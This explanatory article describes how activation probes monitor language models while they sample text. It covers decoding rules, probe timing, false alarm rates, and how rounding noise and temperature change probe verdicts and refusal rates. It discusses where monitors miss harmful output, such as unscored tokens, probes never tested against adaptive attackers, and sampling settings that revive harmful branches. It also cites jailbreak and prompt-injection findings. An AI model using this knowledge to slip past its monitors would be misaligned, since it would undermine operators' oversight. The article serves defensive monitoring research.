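# Monitoring a Language Model's Activations While It Samples Text

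## How a language model samples text and what a monitor reads

Activation monitoring checks a large language model's internal computations while it writes. The model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a small classifier uses them to estimate, for instance, whether the text helps with a cyberattack. Developers use such classifiers to stop a response, or send it for closer review, before the user has all of it. The model samples its text at random, piece by piece, so the same prompt can produce different responses, but the monitor reads only the one sampled this time.

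### Drawing text one token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

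$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The serving software draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then processes the new token to compute the next logits. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, where each token has a piece as long as its probability and the dart lands on the piece of the next token. The model can't compute the logits for token 51 until token 50 has been drawn, so a 500-token response takes 500 passes through the model.

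The sequence of tokens drawn so far is the decoding path. Any particular long path is very improbable, even the most likely one. If the top token had probability 0.45 at every step, the first ten tokens would all be the top choice in about one of every 2,900 runs.

A decoding rule decides how to get from the probabilities to a token. Greedy decoding skips the dart and always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same text every time. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, accordingly ran each arithmetic problem once under greedy decoding but four times at every sampled setting. Temperature sampling keeps the draw and divides all logits by a number $T$ first:

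$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

At $T = 1$, sampling uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most probable tokens, approaching greedy decoding as $T$ goes to 0, and higher temperatures spread it out. Every token keeps a nonzero probability at any temperature above 0, but truncation sets some probabilities to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step. The following example applies these rules to a made-up vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0.

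| Decoding rule | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

Temperature affects which tokens top-p keeps. With $p = 0.9$ and temperature 1, top-p drops token C because A and B already have a combined probability of 0.910. At temperature 2, their combined probability is only 0.814, so top-p keeps C.

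Samplers truncate the distribution because it has a long tail of unlikely tokens. If the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a model sampling 500 tokens is almost certain to draw at least one of them, and it conditions everything afterwards on that token. Deployed systems in 2026 mostly combine temperature with top-p. According to Aboulalaâ, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs all default to temperature 1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports 0.6 with $p = 0.95$, and several leading models now reject any setting but the default. Most monitors in service therefore read sampled text rather than greedily decoded text.

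### Activations and the linear probe

The model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen, to compute the logits. It first looks up a vector for the token, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Part of each update comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the rest comes from a small network that works on each position separately. A mask restricts attention to the current position and earlier ones, so the vector at any position depends only on the text up to that point. The model computes the logits from the vector that leaves the last layer.

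An activation is the vector a model computes in one layer for one token position. A monitor can read activations from any layer, and developers usually choose the layer by testing on held-out data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built the Iris Cyber Probe, which reads the 5,120 numbers that enter layer 26 of Reflection AI's model Beam.

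A probe is the small classifier that turns an activation into a score. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and training had produced $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -1$. A token with activation $(2, 1)$ gives $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, for a score of $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. A token with activation $(0.5, 2)$ gives $0.75 - 2 - 1 = -2.25$, for a score of about 0.10. The line $1.5h_1 - h_2 = 1$ separates points that score above 0.5 from those that score below. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples until harmful text tends to score high and harmless text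 low, without changing the language model.

It's safer to treat the score as a ranking than as a probability. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, and to pick out the uncertain cases, they took those with scores nearest the median rather than 0.5.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply this linear formula at every token of a response as it streams, sometimes concatenating activations from several layers. The more complex Iris Cyber Probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and carries memory from token to token, so its score at one position also reflects earlier ones. Alfano and colleagues call such a probe stateful, and one that uses only the current activation stateless. A stateless probe still has some information about earlier tokens, because attention has already mixed them into the activation.

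### The order of events in one step

The timing of a score relative to the draw matters for everything that a monitor can and can't catch. One step of generation runs like this:

1. The model processes the latest token.
2. It computes activations at that position, layer by layer, and from the last of them the logits.
3. The probe reads the activation at its chosen layer and outputs a token score.
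4. The decoding rule draws the next token.

The token drawn in event 4 has no activation until the model processes it in the following step, so the probe scores each new token one step late. The activation at the current position helps determine the next token's probabilities, so a probe may detect where the text is heading, but it can't detect which token will be drawn. If a response stops at its length limit, its last token gets no score unless the server runs the model once more.

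One step is long enough for an unscored token to reach the user's screen. Alfano and colleagues prevented this in their speed tests by having the receiving program release each token only after its score arrived.

Many servers also speed up generation by speculative decoding, in which a small helper model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. The main model may therefore compute activations for draft tokens that never enter the response. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, avoid monitoring these discarded tokens by reading activations only after the check, when the server has committed to the tokens it will keep.

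### Why developers read activations

The main reason to monitor activations is that it takes little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway to write, so the probe itself is the only addition, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Having a second language model of similar ability read every exchange could double the computation. A smaller second model adds less, but the overhead is still noticeable. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, put it at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku guards Anthropic's larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of comparable accuracy.

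The Iris Cyber Probe performs roughly 690,000 operations per token. Beam uses 23 billion of its parameters on each token, so at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, the probe adds about one part in 67,000 to the computation. The actual overhead in serving is higher, because the system also has to move the scores and wait for them. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on one of the model's own graphics processors, Alfano and colleagues found that output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to an additional processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

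A probe is also faster than a separate classifier. It can produce its score while the model is sampling, whereas a classifier has to run at least one pass of its own before it can produce one. Google has put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini model, and Anthropic uses them in its defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

A probe's main limitation is that it is not general. It works only on the model it was trained on, requires access to that model's activations, and detects only the property labeled in its training data.

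### Three times at which a monitor can read

The earliest useful point to read activations is the end of the prompt. Before writing anything, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefilling. *IntroLM* (2026) describes how attention gathers information from all the earlier tokens into the activation at the last prompt token, which makes that position a natural place to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applies linear probes at the fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's, to predict whether the model will succeed at a task. The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues also monitors only inputs. The sampler hasn't drawn any tokens at this point, so the score doesn't depend on the decoding rule. An alarm can also block a response before its first token. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) treats this as the one setting where probes have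 a clear advantage over the model's output confidence as a sign of false statements. But a score taken this early describes a request, which the model may still refuse.

A monitor that reads during generation scores each token as the response grows. It can respond to what the model writes and interrupt it midway, but it has to decide from an unfinished text. The scores are specific to one sampled response, and another run of the same prompt would produce different ones.

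After the response is finished, a monitor can combine the scores of all its tokens. It can also work from a stored transcript by re-encoding it, which means running the finished text through the model in one pass to recompute the activations. Alfano and colleagues got their training activations this way, partly from conversations that other models had written. A verdict at this stage can block the response only if the operator has held it back.

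An operator can monitor at more than one of these times. In one test from the same study, nearly all the flags came before the answer began. An automated attacker had made 15,507 attempts to get harmful cyber assistance out of Beam, and 1,282 had worked. When the researchers replayed the successful attempts with the Iris Cyber Probe attached, the probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and 24 more during the answer, and it missed 87. However, the attacker had never faced the probe and had no reason to word its prompts to hide their purpose from a probe.

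### Threshold, hits and false alarms

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The alarm may stop the response or pass it to a slower, more accurate check. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses on which it raises an alarm at any point. Lowering the threshold can increase both rates and cannot decrease either.

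For example, a monitor might score three harmful responses at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two harmful responses and one harmless one. A threshold of 0.8 flags no harmless responses but only one harmful one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation. The example has twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless response, and the harmful response scores higher in ten, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

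A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be unusable on its own. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.91 on conversations unlike their training data. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%. On a service that produces a million harmless responses a day, even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms daily. For this reason, Alfano and colleagues report the area under the curve only for false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a version of AUROC that gives more weight to rates between 0.1% and 10%.

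The false positive rate also depends on whether one counts whole conversations or chunks, which are single requests, actions or explanations within a conversation. At the same setting, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations but 10.83% of harmless chunks. Most of the wrongly flagged chunks were in conversations that also contained real harm. Many of the flagged chunks also looked harmful on manual inspection, which suggests that some were mislabeled.

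## How each sampled token changes later activations

A probe's scores vary between runs of the same prompt because the sampler draws different tokens. The model's own computation involves no chance. As long as the weights and the arithmetic stay fixed, the activation at response token $t$ is a function of the prompt $x$ and the tokens drawn so far:

$$h_t = f(x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

The token score also depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far. This is true even for a stateful probe, because its memory comes from the same prompt and tokens. Two runs with the same prompt and the same first 50 tokens therefore have the same first 50 scores. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) extends this point to the sampler, which gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator. If an operator also fixes the decoding rule and the seed, the number that sets the generator's starting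 state, the run draws the same tokens again.

A sampled token can affect every later activation. When the model processes the token, each layer stores two vectors for that position, a key and a value. At later positions, attention compares the current token with the stored keys to determine how much of each stored value to mix in. Activations at earlier positions do not change.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in standard models two different token sequences almost surely produce different activations at the last position. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models. But a linear probe can give two different activations nearly the same score. Replacing one activation $h$ with another, $h'$, changes the score only through $w \cdot (h' - h)$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. This term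 is close to zero if the two texts differ in ways the probe doesn't measure.

Temperature does not appear in $f$. The sampler applies it to the logits after the model has computed them, and it affects only the probability of each path:

$$P_T(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_T(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In the three-token example above, token C is about twice as likely at temperature 2 as at temperature 1, but once the sampler draws C, the next activation is the same at either temperature. Top-k and top-p also affect the next activation only through the token drawn. So if a monitor becomes less accurate at a higher temperature, it must be because the sampled text is different and contains more unlikely prefixes.

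In mixture-of-experts models, the prompt and the tokens so far don't always fully determine the activation. These models send each token through only a few of many small networks, called experts. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of experts for one token can depend on the other requests in the batch.

### Re-encoding a finished response

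Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so running a finished response through the model again recovers the activations the model computed while writing it. This requires the exact token sequence and the full original prompt, including any system instructions the user never saw.

The recovered activations match the live ones up to rounding. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TOPLOC* to help customers check that a provider had run the promised model. They had Llama-3.1-8B write responses one token at a time, then recomputed its last-layer activations in one pass. They compared exponents, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, at token 2,048 in each of 2,000 responses. The exponents agreed for 91.5% of all the activations' numbers and for 99.5% of the 128 largest in each response. Errors grew moderately with token position because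 later tokens read stored keys and values that already contain rounding errors. The researchers did not attach a probe, so it is an inference that probe scores would also match closely, though the flip rates below for runs with matching tokens support it.

Re-encoding a response recovers the scores for that response but gives no information about other responses the model could have sampled. If an archive holds only one response per prompt, an operator has to sample more responses to find out how often a prompt leads to an alarm.

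### Variance between prompts and within a prompt

Suppose an operator picks a prompt $X$ at random from its traffic, samples one response and computes the response score $S$. The law of total variance separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the sampling:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[S \mid X]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid X)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

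The between-prompt part is the variance of the prompts' mean scores. The within-prompt part is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) apply the same split, which is common in statistics, to benchmark scores.

Two equally common prompts, A and B, can have the same mean score but different variances. A always scores 0.18. B scores 0.1 in nine runs out of ten and 0.9 in the other, so its mean is also $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Because the means are equal, the between-prompt variance is zero. B's variance is $0.9 \times 0.08^2 + 0.1 \times 0.72^2 = 0.0576$ and A's is zero, so the within-prompt variance is their average, 0.0288, which is also the total variance. A threshold of 0.5 flags B in one run out of ten and never flags A.

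Whether that is a fault depends on the responses. B may be a harmful request that the model refuses nine times in ten, in which case the monitor should flag only the response where the model complies. If all of B's responses are harmless, the same scores mean a 10% false alarm rate on B. Averaging over many runs would steady the score at 0.18, but then the monitor would never flag B, even when the model complied.

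Two independent runs of B disagree about the alarm with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 18%. In general, if a prompt raises an alarm with probability $q$, the within-prompt variance of its verdict is $q(1-q)$, and two independent runs produce a verdict flip with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is twice that variance. The flip rate peaks at 50% when $q = 0.5$ and is zero only for prompts that always or never raise an alarm.

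Separating within-prompt variance from between-prompt variance requires two or more responses to at least some prompts. An operator who sampled A and B once each would most often see 0.18 and 0.1, which looks like a small, stable difference between prompts. Wang had many answers per question for a large number of models, and found that when comparing two models, the noise from generating different answers usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. That result is about the accuracy of answers, so it shows that within-prompt variance can be large, but not how large it is for a monitor. Wang also points out that lowering the temperature to reduce noise changes the mean, whereas averaging over several samples does not. Likewise, a monitor's mean score may change if developers test it at a low temperature and run it at a higher one.

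### Why greedy decoding can still produce different text

Greedy decoding leaves one path per prompt, so in principle it reduces the within-prompt part to zero. In practice it often doesn't, because servers can add the same numbers in different orders. The order affects the result because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1.

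The order of addition changes with the size of the batch. Each operation runs on the graphics processor as a small program called a kernel, and many kernels split up a sum in whichever way is fastest for the current batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers as $(a+b)+(c+d)$ when the batch has one request and as $a+b+c+d$ when it has four. So the last digits of one user's activations can depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab stresses that repeating exactly the same batch would give the same result. The output looks random to a single user because the load on the server keeps changing.

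A small numerical difference can change which token is chosen when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks a different word in each run, so every later activation is computed from a different prefix.

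Completions of the same prompt often diverge at a single token. Thinking Machines Lab gave the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

The number format strongly affects how often greedy outputs diverge. Many servers use bfloat16, which keeps 7 bits for a number's digits, compared with 10 in float16 and 23 in float32. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model greedily on mathematics problems under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Over 90% of its answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32.

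Rounding also affects temperature sampling. It slightly changes the tokens' probabilities, so two runs with the same seed can sample different tokens. When every run uses new random numbers, however, those numbers should account for far more of the variation than rounding does.

### How often rounding changes a probe's verdict

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how this numerical noise affects probes. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in float32, float16 and bfloat16. The inputs were film-review sentences labelled by sentiment and text messages labelled as spam or not spam. Each model continued each input greedily for 20 tokens. Khatri recorded activations at four depths, at the last prompt token and at generated tokens 5, 10 and 20.

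Khatri trained 768 probes, each either a logistic regression or a small neural network with one or three hidden layers. The total excludes Gemma in float16, whose activations overflowed the format. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one format at batch size 4, then tested it on activations from the other configurations. To count verdict flips, Khatri took 174 pairs of runs that differed in batch size, format or both, applied the same probe to both runs in each pair, and compared the two verdicts on each input.

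The noise had little effect at the prompt, where both runs read identical text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved the activations of the two larger models by about 1% of their length, roughly eight times as far as in float16. This shift hardly grew from layer to layer. Across all paired runs, 0.076% of verdicts flipped.

During generation, the text processed by the paired runs began to differ. With bfloat16, changing the batch size alone altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by token 20 the tokens differed for 25% of inputs. The corresponding figures for float16 were 0.4% and 3.6%. With float32, changing the batch size altered none of the recorded tokens and none of 201,960 verdicts.

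| Where the probe reads | Flips, all inputs | Flips, tokens matched | Flips, tokens differed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

The table pools all 174 pairs and counts an input as matched only if the two runs had the same token at every recorded position. At token 20, inputs with differing tokens made up about a fifth of the comparisons but accounted for about 96% of the flips. Only a third of these inputs had diverged by token 5, which explains much of the rise down that column.

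The first row of the table suggests that the inputs whose text diverged were not simply harder to classify. At the prompt, before any token differed, these inputs flipped at a rate of 0.11%, against 0.07% for the rest. The flip rate after divergence was similar whatever had caused the divergence, between 12.5% and 15.8% for every combination of format and batch size. Khatri concludes that the probe is robust to rounding and that the flips come from the changed text.

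In bfloat16, the same change of batch size changed 2.1% of the model's first tokens but only 0.14% of the probe's verdicts on prompts. Tokens changed more often because the model chooses among some 100,000 of them and the top candidates are often nearly tied, whereas a probe chooses between two classes and most inputs lie well away from its boundary.

### Why accuracy hides the flips

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, so it can stay the same even when individual verdicts change. Suppose a probe is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs in one run. In the next run, it corrects 14 of its mistakes and makes 14 new ones. Accuracy is still 90%, but 28 verdicts have changed. The change in accuracy is the number of corrected verdicts minus the number of newly wrong ones, divided by the number of inputs. The flip rate is the sum of those two numbers, divided by the number of inputs.

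Khatri's flips nearly cancelled out. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts moved from the negative class to the positive and 6,813 moved the other way. As a result, accuracy understated the share of changed verdicts by a factor of two at the prompt and a factor of nine at token 20.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0005. Khatri takes this to mean that the noise disturbs only the few examples within rounding distance of the boundary and leaves the ranking of the rest intact. That is plausible where the tokens matched, but the AUROC can't establish it for the inputs whose text changed. If two harmful responses swap scores, AUROC stays the same, even though one may have started to trigger an alarm and the other stopped. The correlation between the two runs' scores is better evidence for a stable ranking. It was 0.961 at token 20, so the scores were similar but not identical.

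### How far the flip rates carry over

The 2.8% flip rate is not an estimate for a deployed safety monitor. Sentiment and spam are easy to detect, the models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and busy servers use batches that are larger than 16 and more variable. Safety monitors also work on harder cases at low false alarm rates, where more responses lie near the threshold, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive. Longer responses have more chances to diverge.

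Another difficulty is that the labels in this study describe the film review or text message in the prompt. The right answer therefore stays the same whatever the model writes next, and every flip means that one of the two verdicts was wrong. But a harm monitor judges the response itself, so its verdict should flip if one run refuses and the next complies.

The study also didn't use temperature sampling. Two long responses sampled at random from the same prompt will almost always differ, so the 12.9% rate for differing tokens is probably a better guide to temperature sampling than the 2.8% average. It's still only indirect evidence, because greedy runs diverge where two tokens are about equally likely, while random sampling also picks low-probability tokens.

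### Making text and verdicts repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of server load by splitting every sum in the same way whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's greedy answers about Feynman were identical, but serving 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even with an improved attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34% in the serving program SGLang. SGLang also lets users attach a seed to each request, which makes responses repeatable at temperatures above 0. LMSYS still recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

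The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where one request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Their system, CoRun, avoids most of this loss by keeping the fast kernels, processing each prompt alone and padding every generation batch to a fixed size. CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant serving. Its output is guaranteed to be repeatable only as long as the hardware, software and number format stay the same. New kernels can also make output depend on the batch again, so *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) makes batch invariance an acceptance test for kernels that language models write.

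Another option is to use a more precise number format. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores weights in bfloat16 but computes in float32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than when using float32 for both.

Repeatable decoding lets an operator reproduce and investigate an alarm, but it doesn't reduce the variance between seeds. With a fixed seed, prompt B would score either 0.1 every time or 0.9 every time, and the operator would have no sign that the other outcome was possible.

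Khatri also suggests re-encoding the generated text under one fixed configuration before applying the probe. This makes the probe's result for a given text repeatable, but it requires another pass through the model. It can remove only the flips that come from rounding, which are the 0.15% at token 20. The 12.9% would remain, because two different texts still produce different activations when re-encoded.

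Operators can measure per-example agreement by running the same prompts twice under the serving configuration, applying the threshold used in deployment, and counting the verdicts that change. Grouping the results by whether the two runs produced the same tokens separates changes caused by rounding from those caused by different text. Using a new seed for each run extends the test to temperature sampling.

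When alarms are rare, the raw flip rate can look reassuring for a bad reason. If a monitor flags 1% of responses in each run but never the same ones, the two runs still agree on 98% of verdicts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected from chance alone:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e = 0.99^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.9802$, so kappa is about $-0.01$, slightly worse than chance. Khatri's probes had a kappa of 0.999 at the prompt and 0.941 at token 20.

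## Temperature, truncation and the accuracy of a monitor

Temperature, top-k and top-p affect a monitor only through the text the model writes. They change the base rate, the share of responses that are harmful. They also change the text the probe reads, even among responses that should get the same verdict. Finally, they can shift the scores of harmless text, so that a threshold chosen at one temperature produces a different false alarm rate at another. Any of these changes can affect a monitor's accuracy, so a comparison between temperatures means little without knowing which of them could vary in the experiment.

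### How temperature changes the base rate

Suppose that a model's answer to a harmful request depends entirely on its first token. "Sorry" has logit 4 and leads to a refusal, "Sure" has logit 1 and leads to a harmful answer, and every other token is too unlikely to matter. The probability of the harmful branch is then

$$p_T(\text{Sure}) = \frac{e^{1/T}}{e^{4/T} + e^{1/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3/T}}$$

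Greedy decoding always picks "Sorry", and a gap of 3 is far too wide for rounding noise to reverse. Suppose also that the monitor flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones at every temperature. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The table applies these figures to 10,000 responses to different prompts, all with these same two logits.

| Decoding | Harmful branch | Harmful responses | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
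|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.25% | 25 | 22 | 3 | 100 | 18% |
| T = 1 | 4.7% | 474 | 427 | 47 | 95 | 82% |
| T = 1.5 | 11.9% | 1,192 | 1,073 | 119 | 88 | 92% |

The detector is the same in every row. Its precision rises from 18% to 92% only because harmful responses become 48 times as common, and the number of them it misses rises from 3 to 119. An operator who tracked only precision would think the monitor had improved, when the model was actually producing more harmful responses. The true positive rate, the false alarm rate and AUROC don't depend on the base rate, so they are better for comparing temperatures.

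Users can also submit the same prompt repeatedly. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 2.4% at temperature 0.5, 38% at temperature 1 and 72% at temperature 1.5.

### What truncation removes

Temperature doesn't affect whether top-k keeps the harmful branch, because dividing all logits by $T$ leaves their order unchanged. The sampler can draw "Sure" if and only if $k$ is at least 2.

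The tokens that top-p keeps depend on the temperature. With $p = 0.95$ and temperature 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 95.3% and reaches the threshold on its own, so the sampler drops "Sure" and the harmful branch disappears. At a temperature of about 1.02, the probability of "Sorry" falls below 95% and the harmful branch returns, its rate jumping from zero to 5%. With $p = 0.8$, the branch would not return until the temperature reached about 2.16. A small increase in temperature can therefore open a branch that never appeared in testing.

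Truncation also affects how much nonsense text the probe is applied to. Suppose the candidates for the next token are one sensible token and 100,000 senseless ones, each with a logit 14 lower. At temperature 1, the senseless tokens have a combined probability of 7.7%, and top-p with $p = 0.9$ removes them all. At temperature 2, their combined probability is 98.9%, and the same rule keeps about 90,000 of them. Top-k with $k = 20$ would keep only 19, with a combined probability of 1.7% after renormalization.

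Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, ran into this problem with Llama-3.1-8B, which by default uses top-p sampling at 0.9 with no top-k limit. An automatic check for incoherent or repetitive text flagged 70.5% of the model's responses at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. For their main experiments, they switched this model to p-less sampling, a truncation rule that adapts to how spread out the probabilities are.

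### Refusals at higher temperatures

Real models do lose refusals as the temperature rises. Howard and colleagues gave seven open models 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks, about half of which call for a refusal. For each prompt, they generated one greedy response and ten sampled responses at each of three temperatures, all of at most 128 tokens. They used a vote of three classifier models to decide whether each response was a refusal. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of sampled responses to prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding were still coherent refusals. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one benchmark.

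The next table gives the share of prompts the model refused under greedy decoding for which at least one of the ten samples was coherent and not a refusal.

| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
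| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The rate rises with temperature in every row. Differences between rows are harder to interpret because each model had its own truncation settings. For example, Qwen2.5-7B used a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, while the Gemma models used a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64.

The lost refusals were concentrated in a minority of prompts. When Qwen2.5-7B was sampled at temperature 2 on harmful prompts it had refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of its responses were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had the same 6.2% chance, about 47% of prompts would have produced at least one such response in ten tries. In the table, which covers nearly the same prompts, the figure is 25%. Most prompts therefore almost always led to a refusal, and a smaller group was close to the borderline.

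When sampling replaces a refusal with another response, that response is not always harmful. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, and a response can avoid refusing without providing anything dangerous. In one group of 31 prompts, where the greedy response had opened helpfully and then declined, 104 of 310 samples at temperature 2 were coherent non-refusals, but only 31 of the 310 were harmful. For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, between 0.7% and 1.4% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model.

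Other evidence on harm points the same way but is weaker. Howard and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) as showing that changing only the decoding settings can substantially raise the rate of harmful answers. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email. On 300 prompts, attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded 46.0% of the time under greedy decoding, 48.4% at temperature 0.3 and 52.1% at temperature 0.7. The confidence intervals overlap, so the increase could be due to chance.

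Temperature raises the base rate of only some kinds of failure. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 factual questions, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in all four models. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024), average accuracy was also stable from 0 to 1, although results on individual problems varied significantly. Above 1, text from GPT-3.5, an older model, quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6. The base rate for a monitor of factual errors may therefore stay almost the same across the usual range of settings, while the base rate for a monitor of harmful compliance may change.

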